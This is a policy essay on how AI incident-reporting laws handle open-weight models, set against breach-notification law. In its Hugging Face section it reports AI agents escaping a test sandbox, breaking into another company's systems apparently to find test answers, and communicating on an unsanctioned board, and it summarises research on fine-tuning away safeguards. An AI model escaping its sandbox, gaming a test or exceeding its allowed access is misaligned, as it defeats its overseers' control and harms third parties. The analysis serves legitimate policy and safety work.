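# AI incident reporting triggers for open-weight models, and the lessons of breach-notification law

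## What an incident trigger is, and what changes when weights are public

Incident-reporting laws require organisations to tell a public authority when certain things go wrong. In the United States, hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, airlines must report certain accidents and collisions, and makers of medical devices must report malfunctions (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The European Union, California and New York have now enacted reporting duties for AI. Every such law needs a trigger, meaning the legal description of the facts that require someone to file a report.

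Several AI triggers cover the theft of a model or its escape from its developer's control. These triggers only work if the developer still controls access to the model, and many developers publish their models for anyone to download. Theft is then no longer possible, but other people may still misuse the model, remove its protections or find dangers that nobody knew about at release. There is no settled way to draft a rule for what the developer should then have to report. Breach-notification law, which requires an organisation to warn people or a regulator when someone compromises personal data it holds, offers two decades of experience with a similar problem.

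### Weights, derivatives and a release that nobody can undo

A trained AI model consists mainly of numbers, often billions of them, called model weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and whoever has them can run, copy and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ranks the ways of sharing a model from fully closed to fully open. In the middle are chatbots and APIs (channels through which other programs send requests to the model), where the developer keeps the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are also public. People often call such models open source, even when, as with Meta's Llama models, the licences are restrictive and the training code is not released.

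People who download a model can usually change it. Through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data, they can adapt it to a minority language or to writing medical notes at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The changed version is called a derivative. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write the examples. Filters outside the model are even easier to remove, since a user who controls the computer can switch them off. Ordinary users don't need the skill to do any of this, because one competent team can strip the safeguards and republish the derivative for them to download and run.

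The developer can't reverse any of these steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own computers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting platforms can delete a model's page, which deters many casual wrongdoers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer can also publish a repaired version, but can't be sure that users will switch to it.

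The developer also loses sight of how the model is used. A company that serves a model through an API can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once it has published the weights, it has no central point from which to do this. The difference is one of degree, because closed developers miss things too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. But those people could complain to a provider that had records to check. Someone harmed by a derivative on a stranger's server may not know which model was involved, let alone who first trained it. Tse and colleagues list partial substitutes for direct observation, such as inspecting publicly hosted derivatives and planting fingerprints in the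 weights so that investigators can trace copies, but they accept that such indirect monitoring leaves the gap open.

Theft would produce much the same dangers as publication, and possibly worse ones, since thieves skip the precautions that a responsible developer takes before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two cases still differ greatly for a reporting law, because a theft is an event that an investigator can date and a company may want to hide, whereas developers announce their releases. The report also describes a dispute over how to regulate open-weight models, with some proposing stricter requirements and others proposing exemptions, including from reporting duties.

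### The five parts of a trigger

Breach-notification law shows what a trigger contains. California's governor signed the first American breach-notification statute, S.B. 1386, on September 25, 2002, and it took effect on July 1, 2003, according to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart* (2014). The bill's text, which the law firm Steptoe reproduces, explains that victims of identity theft need prompt warning because they must act quickly to limit the damage. Alabama became the last state to pass such a law in 2018, and Dempsey's *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource* counts laws in every state, in Washington, D.C., and in three US territories (Puerto Rico, Guam and the Virgin Islands). In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, according to National Law Review's *EDPB publishes guidelines examples regarding data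 breach notification*.

A trigger in any of these laws, or in an AI law, has five parts.

| Part | What it settles | What public weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What must have happened | Theft drops out; misuse, removal of safeguards and newly found dangers remain |
| Harm threshold | How likely or how serious harm must be | Harm happens on other people's computers, where the developer can seldom measure it |
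| Exclusions | Which facts lift the duty | Drafters must decide whether publication should itself lift it |
| Reporter | Who must file, and with whom | The developer, the hosting platform and the maker of a derivative each know part of the story |
| Moment of knowledge | When the reporter counts as knowing, so that the deadline starts to run | News reaches the developer second-hand, if at all |

Suppose an employee of a Californian company leaves a work laptop on a train, and the laptop holds an unprotected file with the names and Social Security numbers of 2,000 California customers. EFDPO's *EDPB adopts Guidelines on examples regarding data breach notification* (2021) lists lost or stolen devices among the breaches that European regulators considered most common. The text of California's statute as of January 2025, published by FindLaw, supplies four of the five parts.

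The event is the "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" in a way that compromises its security, confidentiality or integrity. Leaving the laptop on a train does not by itself meet this definition. The duty arises when the company knows, or reasonably believes, that an unauthorised person has acquired the file, so the company has to judge what happened to the laptop after it was left behind.

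California sets no harm threshold, so the company must write to its customers even if nobody ever misuses the numbers. For the same loss in Europe, the GDPR would require the company to quickly assess the risk and decide whether it must notify anyone. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on data breach notification examples*, the company must keep an internal record of the breach in every case. An inspector could therefore find a written record of a breach that the company had lawfully not reported to its regulator.

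Two exclusions could spare the Californian company from giving notice. If it had encrypted the file, it would owe no notice unless the finder had probably obtained the key as well. If a colleague picked up the laptop in good faith on the company's business and neither used the data nor passed it on, the statute would not treat the episode as a breach. The laptop is lost in every version, so whether the company must report the loss depends on how the statute words its trigger.

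Who must report depends on whose data it is. A business that owns or licenses the data must tell the customers and, if it must notify more than 500 Californians, send a sample copy of the notice to the state's Attorney General. If the laptop had belonged to a payroll contractor that only maintained the file, the contractor would have had to tell the data's owner immediately.

California's deadline for warning customers of a data breach runs from "discovery or notification" of the breach. Since January 1, 2026, a company has had 30 calendar days from discovery to warn its customers, with allowance for police needs and for working out the scope of the breach, as Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains. If a contractor lost the data, the owner's 30 days start when the contractor tells the owner. Even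 with only two companies, the law needs a rule for when knowledge passes from one to the other, and an open-weight model may pass through many more hands.

Wei and Heim take a broader view, describing a whole reporting system in seven dimensions: its policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what the recipient does afterwards. They have no dimension specifically for exclusions or the moment of knowledge, although in the laptop case these decide whether and when anybody hears about the loss. They also show how vague drafting can undermine reporting. When the US road-safety regulator left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that there were defects, or that the problems concerned safety. One of them later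 recalled vehicles over the same issues the regulator had raised.

Only compulsory reporting has a trigger in this sense. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) discuss it alongside voluntary reporting, which authorities or professional bodies invite, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. They recommend running all three together, since each misses incidents on its own. The case for combining them is even stronger when weights are public, because the people who notice a problem will often have no duty to report it.

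### Harm that happened and harm that nearly did

Existing definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must already have occurred. According to Sidhu and colleagues, most policy definitions require that it has. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also requires harm to have occurred, and the reporting deadline depends on the kind of harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen otherwise.

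Public collections of incidents have broader criteria. The AI Incident Database, which relies on public submissions, accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", and the similar AIAAIC Repository also includes events that could cause harm. Some of the categories in California's SB 53 require actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed.

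Which side is right depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim distinguish safety learning (using past incidents to prevent new ones) from accountability (holding companies responsible for harm). One system rarely serves both purposes, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candid reporting that safety learning depends on.

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are common and mainly useful for learning. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm an authority, and Wei and Heim warn against setting thresholds so low that the system fills with reports of doubtful value.

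Public weights complicate the choice because some of the most important facts about them emerge before even a near miss. Wei and Heim call a dangerous condition in a system a hazard. Exposure to the outside world turns it into a "situation", which may lead to a near miss or a harm event. For example, a researcher might find that a few hours of fine-tuning make a published model competent at attacking computer networks, before anyone has used it in an attack. The developer of a closed model could withdraw access to fine-tuning or retrain the model before anyone exploited the discovery, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot remove the hazard from the copies already on other people's computers.

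A trigger limited to realised harm would leave out the researcher's finding. An open-weight developer can learn of such findings, since researchers publish their results and often write to the developer first. Harm that a derivative does on a stranger's machine is much harder for the developer to discover, so this trigger would tie the duty to report to the events the developer is least likely to see.

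Sidhu and colleagues leave open where a near miss begins and how to count incidents. If the harm from one model is spread over many separate deployments, it is unclear whether an authority should record one incident or hundreds. This question may seldom arise for a closed model with a single operator, but it arises almost by default for an open-weight model with thousands of independent users. A threshold that requires a certain amount of harm from a single incident could therefore miss a large total made up of many small harms.

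### Where the comparison with data breaches stops

A developer that publishes weights gives up custody of them on purpose, unlike a company that loses a laptop holding customer data. Breach law treats the unwanted loss of control as the event to report, and a regulator has little use for a report that a developer has done what it publicly announced. California's statute offers a small precedent for excluding deliberate publication, because its definition of personal information leaves out information lawfully made available to the public from government records.

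The audience for a warning also differs. A customer who learns that a stranger has her Social Security number can watch her accounts. Nobody can list the people a derivative model might harm, so a report about public weights has to reach someone who can act on it, perhaps an authority, a hosting platform or the businesses that have built on the model.

After a data breach or a public release of model weights, copies cannot be recalled, and the original holder learns of the consequences late, from other people. Breach law's experience with harm thresholds, exclusions, who must report and what counts as knowledge should therefore carry over better than its definition of a breach.

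A developer may also give up custody of a model's weights in stages. The Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Copying the weights during the earlier stages would have been theft, which a trigger based on custody could catch, but once they were public, anyone could download them.

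## Theft, escape and loss of control in current AI incident laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of these incidents. It covers interference with model weights, mass harm, loss of control, and deception of the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Only the deception category applies before anyone has been harmed.

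SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Other developers have no duty to report. A frontier developer is still covered if it publishes its model's weights. Under the statute, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open-weight release well. The statute also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

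### California's four kinds of incident, applied to a published model

The weights category covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Exfiltration means moving data out of the system that is supposed to hold it. The injury requirement makes this a weak trigger for reporting theft, even for closed models. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best unreleased model, the company would not have to report it to California under this category unless the theft led to a death or injury.

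The statute does not define "unauthorized", which makes the word hard to apply to a published model. Anyone may download the weights, so downloading them can't be unauthorised. Modification is less clear, because some developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain changes. Suppose a licence forbids removing safeguards, and someone removes the model's refusals and follows its instructions to build a bomb that injures a passer-by. California's Attorney General could argue that this was an unauthorised modification that resulted in bodily injury. On that reading, a developer with a strict licence would have more to report than one that permits everything, even if their models were equally dangerous.

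The category is probably best read as protecting copies in the developer's care, since "access" and "exfiltration" only make sense for weights that somebody is guarding. It could still apply to an open-weight model if an intruder broke into the platform that hosts the official copy and swapped in a sabotaged file. That would be an unauthorised modification, even though anyone may download the model.

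The mass-harm category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, including its deployment, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

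Most of this category still applies after a developer publishes a model's weights. Because deployment includes releasing weights, a developer could have to report a biological attack that someone planned with a downloaded copy. The wording on cyberattacks is narrower. It covers an attack that a derivative model runs alone for a gang, but not one in which the gang uses the derivative as a tool and directs each step, however much damage results. The developer sees neither kind of attack, but it would have to find out which one had happened.

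A published model can also still evade its user's control, even when the developer does not control that copy. Under the mass-harm category, though, such an escape counts only above the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. The developer's duty to report covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but the statute does not settle whether a model still counts as the developer's after someone else retrains it.

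The loss-of-control category has a much lower threshold, since one injury is enough. It covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but doesn't specify whose control must be lost. If only the developer's control counts, the category hardly fits a published model, because the developer gave up control on release. If the user's control also counts, as it does in the definition of catastrophic risk, a developer would have to report when an AI agent (a program that uses a model to act on its own) acts outside its user's control and injures someone. For a published model, the threshold for reporting a runaway agent is therefore either one injury or more than 50, depending on how a court reads "loss of control".

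The deception category doesn't require an injury. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count. Deceiving a user isn't enough, and a copy running on someone else's machine has no developer controls to subvert.

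The category can still apply to the developer's own copies. If a company keeps running a model after publishing it and catches the model disabling the company's monitoring, it may have to report this, and the finding would matter to everyone who has downloaded the same weights. For copies the developer doesn't control, California requires no report until harm has occurred, so a developer would have no duty to report a researcher's finding that fine-tuning makes its published model good at hacking.

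### New York's broader list and its repeal

New York began with a broader definition. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025. That version defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". One was the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. The others were autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, the critical failure of controls (including controls on modifying the model), and unauthorised use.

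Of the items on this list, theft, inadvertent release and escape do not apply to a published model. Malicious use does, and so does autonomous behaviour that no user requested, wherever the model is running. The clause on controls could also apply. If a developer had trained its model to resist harmful fine-tuning and somebody defeated that resistance, the developer might have had to report the failure even if nobody had yet used the altered model to cause harm.

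A popular open-weight model may attract a lot of petty misuse, and the list's only filter was the phrase about demonstrable evidence of increased risk, which each developer would have had to interpret for itself.

The act also limited when critical harm inflicted by another person counted as the developer's. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or mitigate the harm. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The change mattered more for open-weight developers than for closed ones, because harm from a published model is nearly always inflicted by someone other than the developer.

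The broader definition lasted a little over three months. Hochul had signed the act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original article and replaces its list with California's four kinds of incident. Theft that causes no injury is no longer reportable in New York, and neither is malicious use of weights that falls short of mass harm. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

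Legislators did win a shorter deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. The final law gives developers 72 hours, which can start once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This is a real gain for closed models but adds little for published ones, because the narrower list leaves their developers with few events to report.

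New York may be able to restore some of the lost reporting coverage without new legislation. Cooley notes that the amended law gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, including power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". California's law gives its agency no similar power. It is uncertain whether the New York office could use this power to require reports of events outside the statutory definition.

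Illinois also adopted California's four categories in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Reports are due within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and they go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

All three states also require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This shortens the deadline for such incidents without widening the definition. If a developer learned that someone was about to use a derivative of its model to poison a water supply, the 24-hour rule would not apply, because no critical safety incident would have happened yet.

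### The European Code and the bills in Congress

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a separate reporting deadline for each type of incident. As under the AI Act, signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights. That term covers access to or transfer of a model's weights or associated assets, whether by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself.

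The Code therefore treats theft as reportable in its own right. This is slightly at odds with the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm to have occurred. Once a model is published, everyone has permission to copy its weights, so nobody who does so is an unauthorised actor. But if an agent running on public weights copied them to another server without instructions, that would still fit the literal definition of self-exfiltration. The weights would be no less secret than before, but a model starting to replicate itself would be well worth reporting. Cyberattacks that involve a published model can also fall within the five-day rule. The Code's separate commitment to protect weights against theft, however, ends for a model when the developer publishes it.

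Several U.S. bills would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the House of Representatives with Democrat Lori Trahan in July 2026. The bill starts from California's four kinds of incident but removes the injury requirement from the weights category and from loss of control, so a company would have to report stolen weights even if no one had been harmed.

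That change makes the theft trigger much stronger for closed models, but it creates a difficulty for published ones because the bill keeps "unauthorized modification" in the definition. California's injury requirement would screen out nearly all of the altered models that people share online. Without it, a developer whose licence forbids removing safeguards might have to report every public derivative that lacks them. The sponsors probably had only theft in mind, because *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, mentions access and exfiltration in its summary of this category but not modification. Elsewhere the bill requires developers to secure their "nonpublic model weights", and adding "nonpublic" to the incident definition would exclude derivatives of published models.

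The July text has another gap that affects open-weight models. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons, now including cyber weapons, but only "assistance that is not publicly available". A developer that has published its weights could argue that whatever the model can explain is now publicly available. California's exclusion for public information avoids this problem because it applies only to information available from a source other than a foundation model. The FRONTIER bill has the same exclusion further down, but it doesn't fix the earlier phrase.

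The bill does class the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Because nobody can recall released weights, that assessment may be more useful than any later incident report.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) compared the new version in December with two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would act while the developer still holds the weights,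 when a refusal can still have an effect. Another House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), focuses on reports from certain model developers to the Secretary of Commerce. None of these bills has become law.

The table compares what each definition requires before any harm has occurred.

| Definition | Theft of weights | Runaway model | Malicious use of public weights |
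|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York and Illinois under their current texts | No report | Report only if the model deceives its developer and the other conditions are met | No report |
| New York's original RAISE Act | Report if there is evidence of increased risk | Report on the same condition | Report on the same condition |
| EU Code of Practice | Report if the breach is serious | Report if the model copies its own weights or attacks other systems, and the breach is serious | Report if the use is a serious cyberattack |
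| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Report | Report | No report |

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open-weight models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched outside software, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

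Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the three state laws may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. The break-in caused no injuries and limited financial loss, which rules out every category except deception. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have used every means they could find to finish the task without trying to hide anything. OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skills rather than deception, so the exclusion for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" arguably doesn't apply. The hardest element of the deception category to satisfy is a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, because a break-in with limited losses falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

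KQED reached the same conclusion more directly, reporting that California's law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute's exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests meant to provoke the particular deception. Another case in KQED's report comes closer to fitting the exclusion. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos did so, then got onto the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do.

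Later evidence strengthens part of the case for a duty to report. The evaluation group METR, which investigated the incident in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. This looks more like subverting a developer's controls than the conduct described in the July accounts. The finding doesn't establish whether the agents used deception or whether the incident demonstrated increased catastrophic risk.

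Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a company must establish whether a model deceived it, and what this implies for catastrophic risk, before it can know whether an incident is reportable. An authority would want the report to help answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even without harm, and would extend the duty to unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. They consider a wide trigger tolerable because the reports are short. California's form needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

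Their argument is even stronger for open-weight models. A developer that has trouble classifying the behaviour of agents on its own network will know far less about a copy running elsewhere. The short form also has no required entry for the model's version or for changes that someone made to it, and an authority dealing with a derivative would need both. But Arnold and Llerena mainly recommend that transparency laws concentrate on models that companies use internally and have not released, where the company has nearly all the information. When weights are published, users, researchers and hosting platforms hold much of the information.

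Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but doesn't regard the work as finished. He said he and Governor Gavin Newsom had worked hard on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill a year earlier, and SB 53 passed only after Wiener softened it. This is a good explanation of why the definition is narrow, but it doesn't answer the objection that the definition misses important events.

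SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Members of the public can report incidents too. The summaries might have alerted the state to the Hugging Face break-in, but they would not cover published copies, which are not in internal use.

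The public can't yet judge how SB 53 is working. Incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from California's public records law, and the agency's first annual summary, which will give anonymised, combined figures, is not due until 2027. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the break-in, but that doesn't establish whether it filed a report under SB 53. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 1, 2029.

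The FRONTIER bill would have made the duty much clearer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post by a non-lawyer on the forum LessWrong, reads the bill's loss-of-control category as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. That seems right for a developer's own sandbox, since the category doesn't require injury or a showing of catastrophic risk.

The result would be different if a security firm had run the same test on an open-weight model it had downloaded, and its agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face in the same way. The agents would have subverted the firm's controls, not the developer's, so California's deception category could not apply. Without harm, the other three categories could not apply either. The developer would have nothing to report, and neither would the security firm, because it didn't train the model. Under the FRONTIER bill, the developer might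 have to report a loss of control, but only if that includes a user's loss of control. The developer would probably first hear of the event from Hugging Face or the press.

### Where a theft trigger still works

Theft remains a useful trigger for an open-weight developer before release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and anyone could then download them. Under New York's original wording, this would have counted as misappropriation of weights if the model was large enough and the leak was evidence of increased risk. California's current law would not have required a report even for a much larger model, unless the leak led to injury.

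A leak of weights before release would matter even if the developer planned to publish them. A thief who took Z.AI's GLM-5.3 during partner testing, for example, would have had the model before the developer knew what it could do. Under SB 53, giving a model to others mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. The law requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. If the weights of a model covered by the law leaked during testing, outsiders could be running it before any of this information was available, and a theft report might be the authority's only early warning.

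Deadlines also matter. If a developer discovered a theft a week before a planned release, the EU Code's five-day rule would require a report while the developer could still postpone publication or warn its partners. California's 15-day deadline, even if the law did not require an injury, would allow the report to arrive eight days after the weights became public. New York's original 72-hour deadline would have left four days to act before the release.

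Theft also still matters for versions that the developer has not released. A company may publish a small model and keep a larger one for its own services, or publish this year's version while training the next. SB 53 draws this distinction in its security rules, which require large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights", but its definition of an incident refers only to the weights of a frontier model. A drafter who wanted to use the distinction would need to decide which versions count as separate models.

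Whether a theft should be reportable should depend on what the thief gains beyond the public version. Stealing a larger, unreleased model from the same family could give an attacker abilities that no public model has. But stealing a copy of the published model from before its safety training might add very little, because others can already remove that training from the public weights at low cost.

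## What can still go wrong after weights are released

Publishing a model's weights makes stealing that version pointless, but five other things can still go wrong. Some are events that are easy to date, which matters for any law that counts days from an event. Others are conditions that last as long as copies exist.

| Event | What has happened | Single event or continuing condition |
|---|---|---|
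| Removal of safeguards | Someone alters the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, or switches off the filters around it | Each alteration is an event; once an altered copy is public, the lack of safeguards continues |
| Malicious use | Someone uses the model, altered or not, to harm others or to try to | Each use is an event; across thousands of users, misuse continues |
| Discovery of an unreported capability | Someone shows that the model can do something dangerous that its developer had not disclosed | The discovery is an event; the capability has existed since release |
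| Tampering with distributed files | Someone plants harmful changes in files that other people download in good faith | The upload is an event; its effects continue in every downloaded copy |
| Action against the user's wishes | The running model does something harmful that the person running it did not want | Each episode is an event; the tendency behind it continues |

These events often follow one another, but either can happen alone. Suppose a hobbyist removes the refusal safeguards from a published model and uploads the result, and a year later a gang uses it to break into a hospital's network. The hobbyist's version might never have harmed anyone, and the gang might have picked a model that never refused anything.

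### Removing safeguards

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This is so common that it is closer to a normal feature of open-weight models than to an incident.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened with harmless, commonly used training data. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its appointment notes could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests without anyone noticing.

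Licences rarely distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2% had a model card (the document that describes a model to its users) that mentioned an acceptable use policy, and 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which place almost no restrictions on use. Even if a court read "unauthorized modification" in California's law to include breaking a licence, most popular models would have almost no licence restrictions to break.

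### What an attacker gains by fine-tuning

The risk from losing safeguards depends on what the model can do without them. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported attacking it in this way before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

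Researchers trained a model to comply with unsafe requests using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainer wants. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss further on specialist biology data and taught it to use a web browser better. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528.

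The extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. Wallace and colleagues tested it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles with a hidden answer to find. Its score on the professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and without hints it failed every simulated network attack. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management.

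Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better than they did, because their training sets were small and their tools basic. Tools and training data have improved since 2025, so a developer's estimate of the worst case can go out of date even though the published weights have stayed the same.

A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data without documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training data, and the filtered models did no worse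 on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related biology text over 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this, for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

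Filtering has a serious gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The fine-tuning attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a determined attacker could run a much longer one. The experiment used factual knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous skill and tested models far smaller than those at the frontier.

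OpenAI had less success with its filter. It cut several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss, yet the model did as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work when it removes a whole scientific field, but that its success may depend heavily on how developers do it. They leave open whether it works for cybersecurity, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

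### Capabilities that outsiders discover

Outsiders keep testing a model after its release and may find abilities that the developer never mentioned. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Firefox's programmers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases in this way, for roughly $1,000 each.

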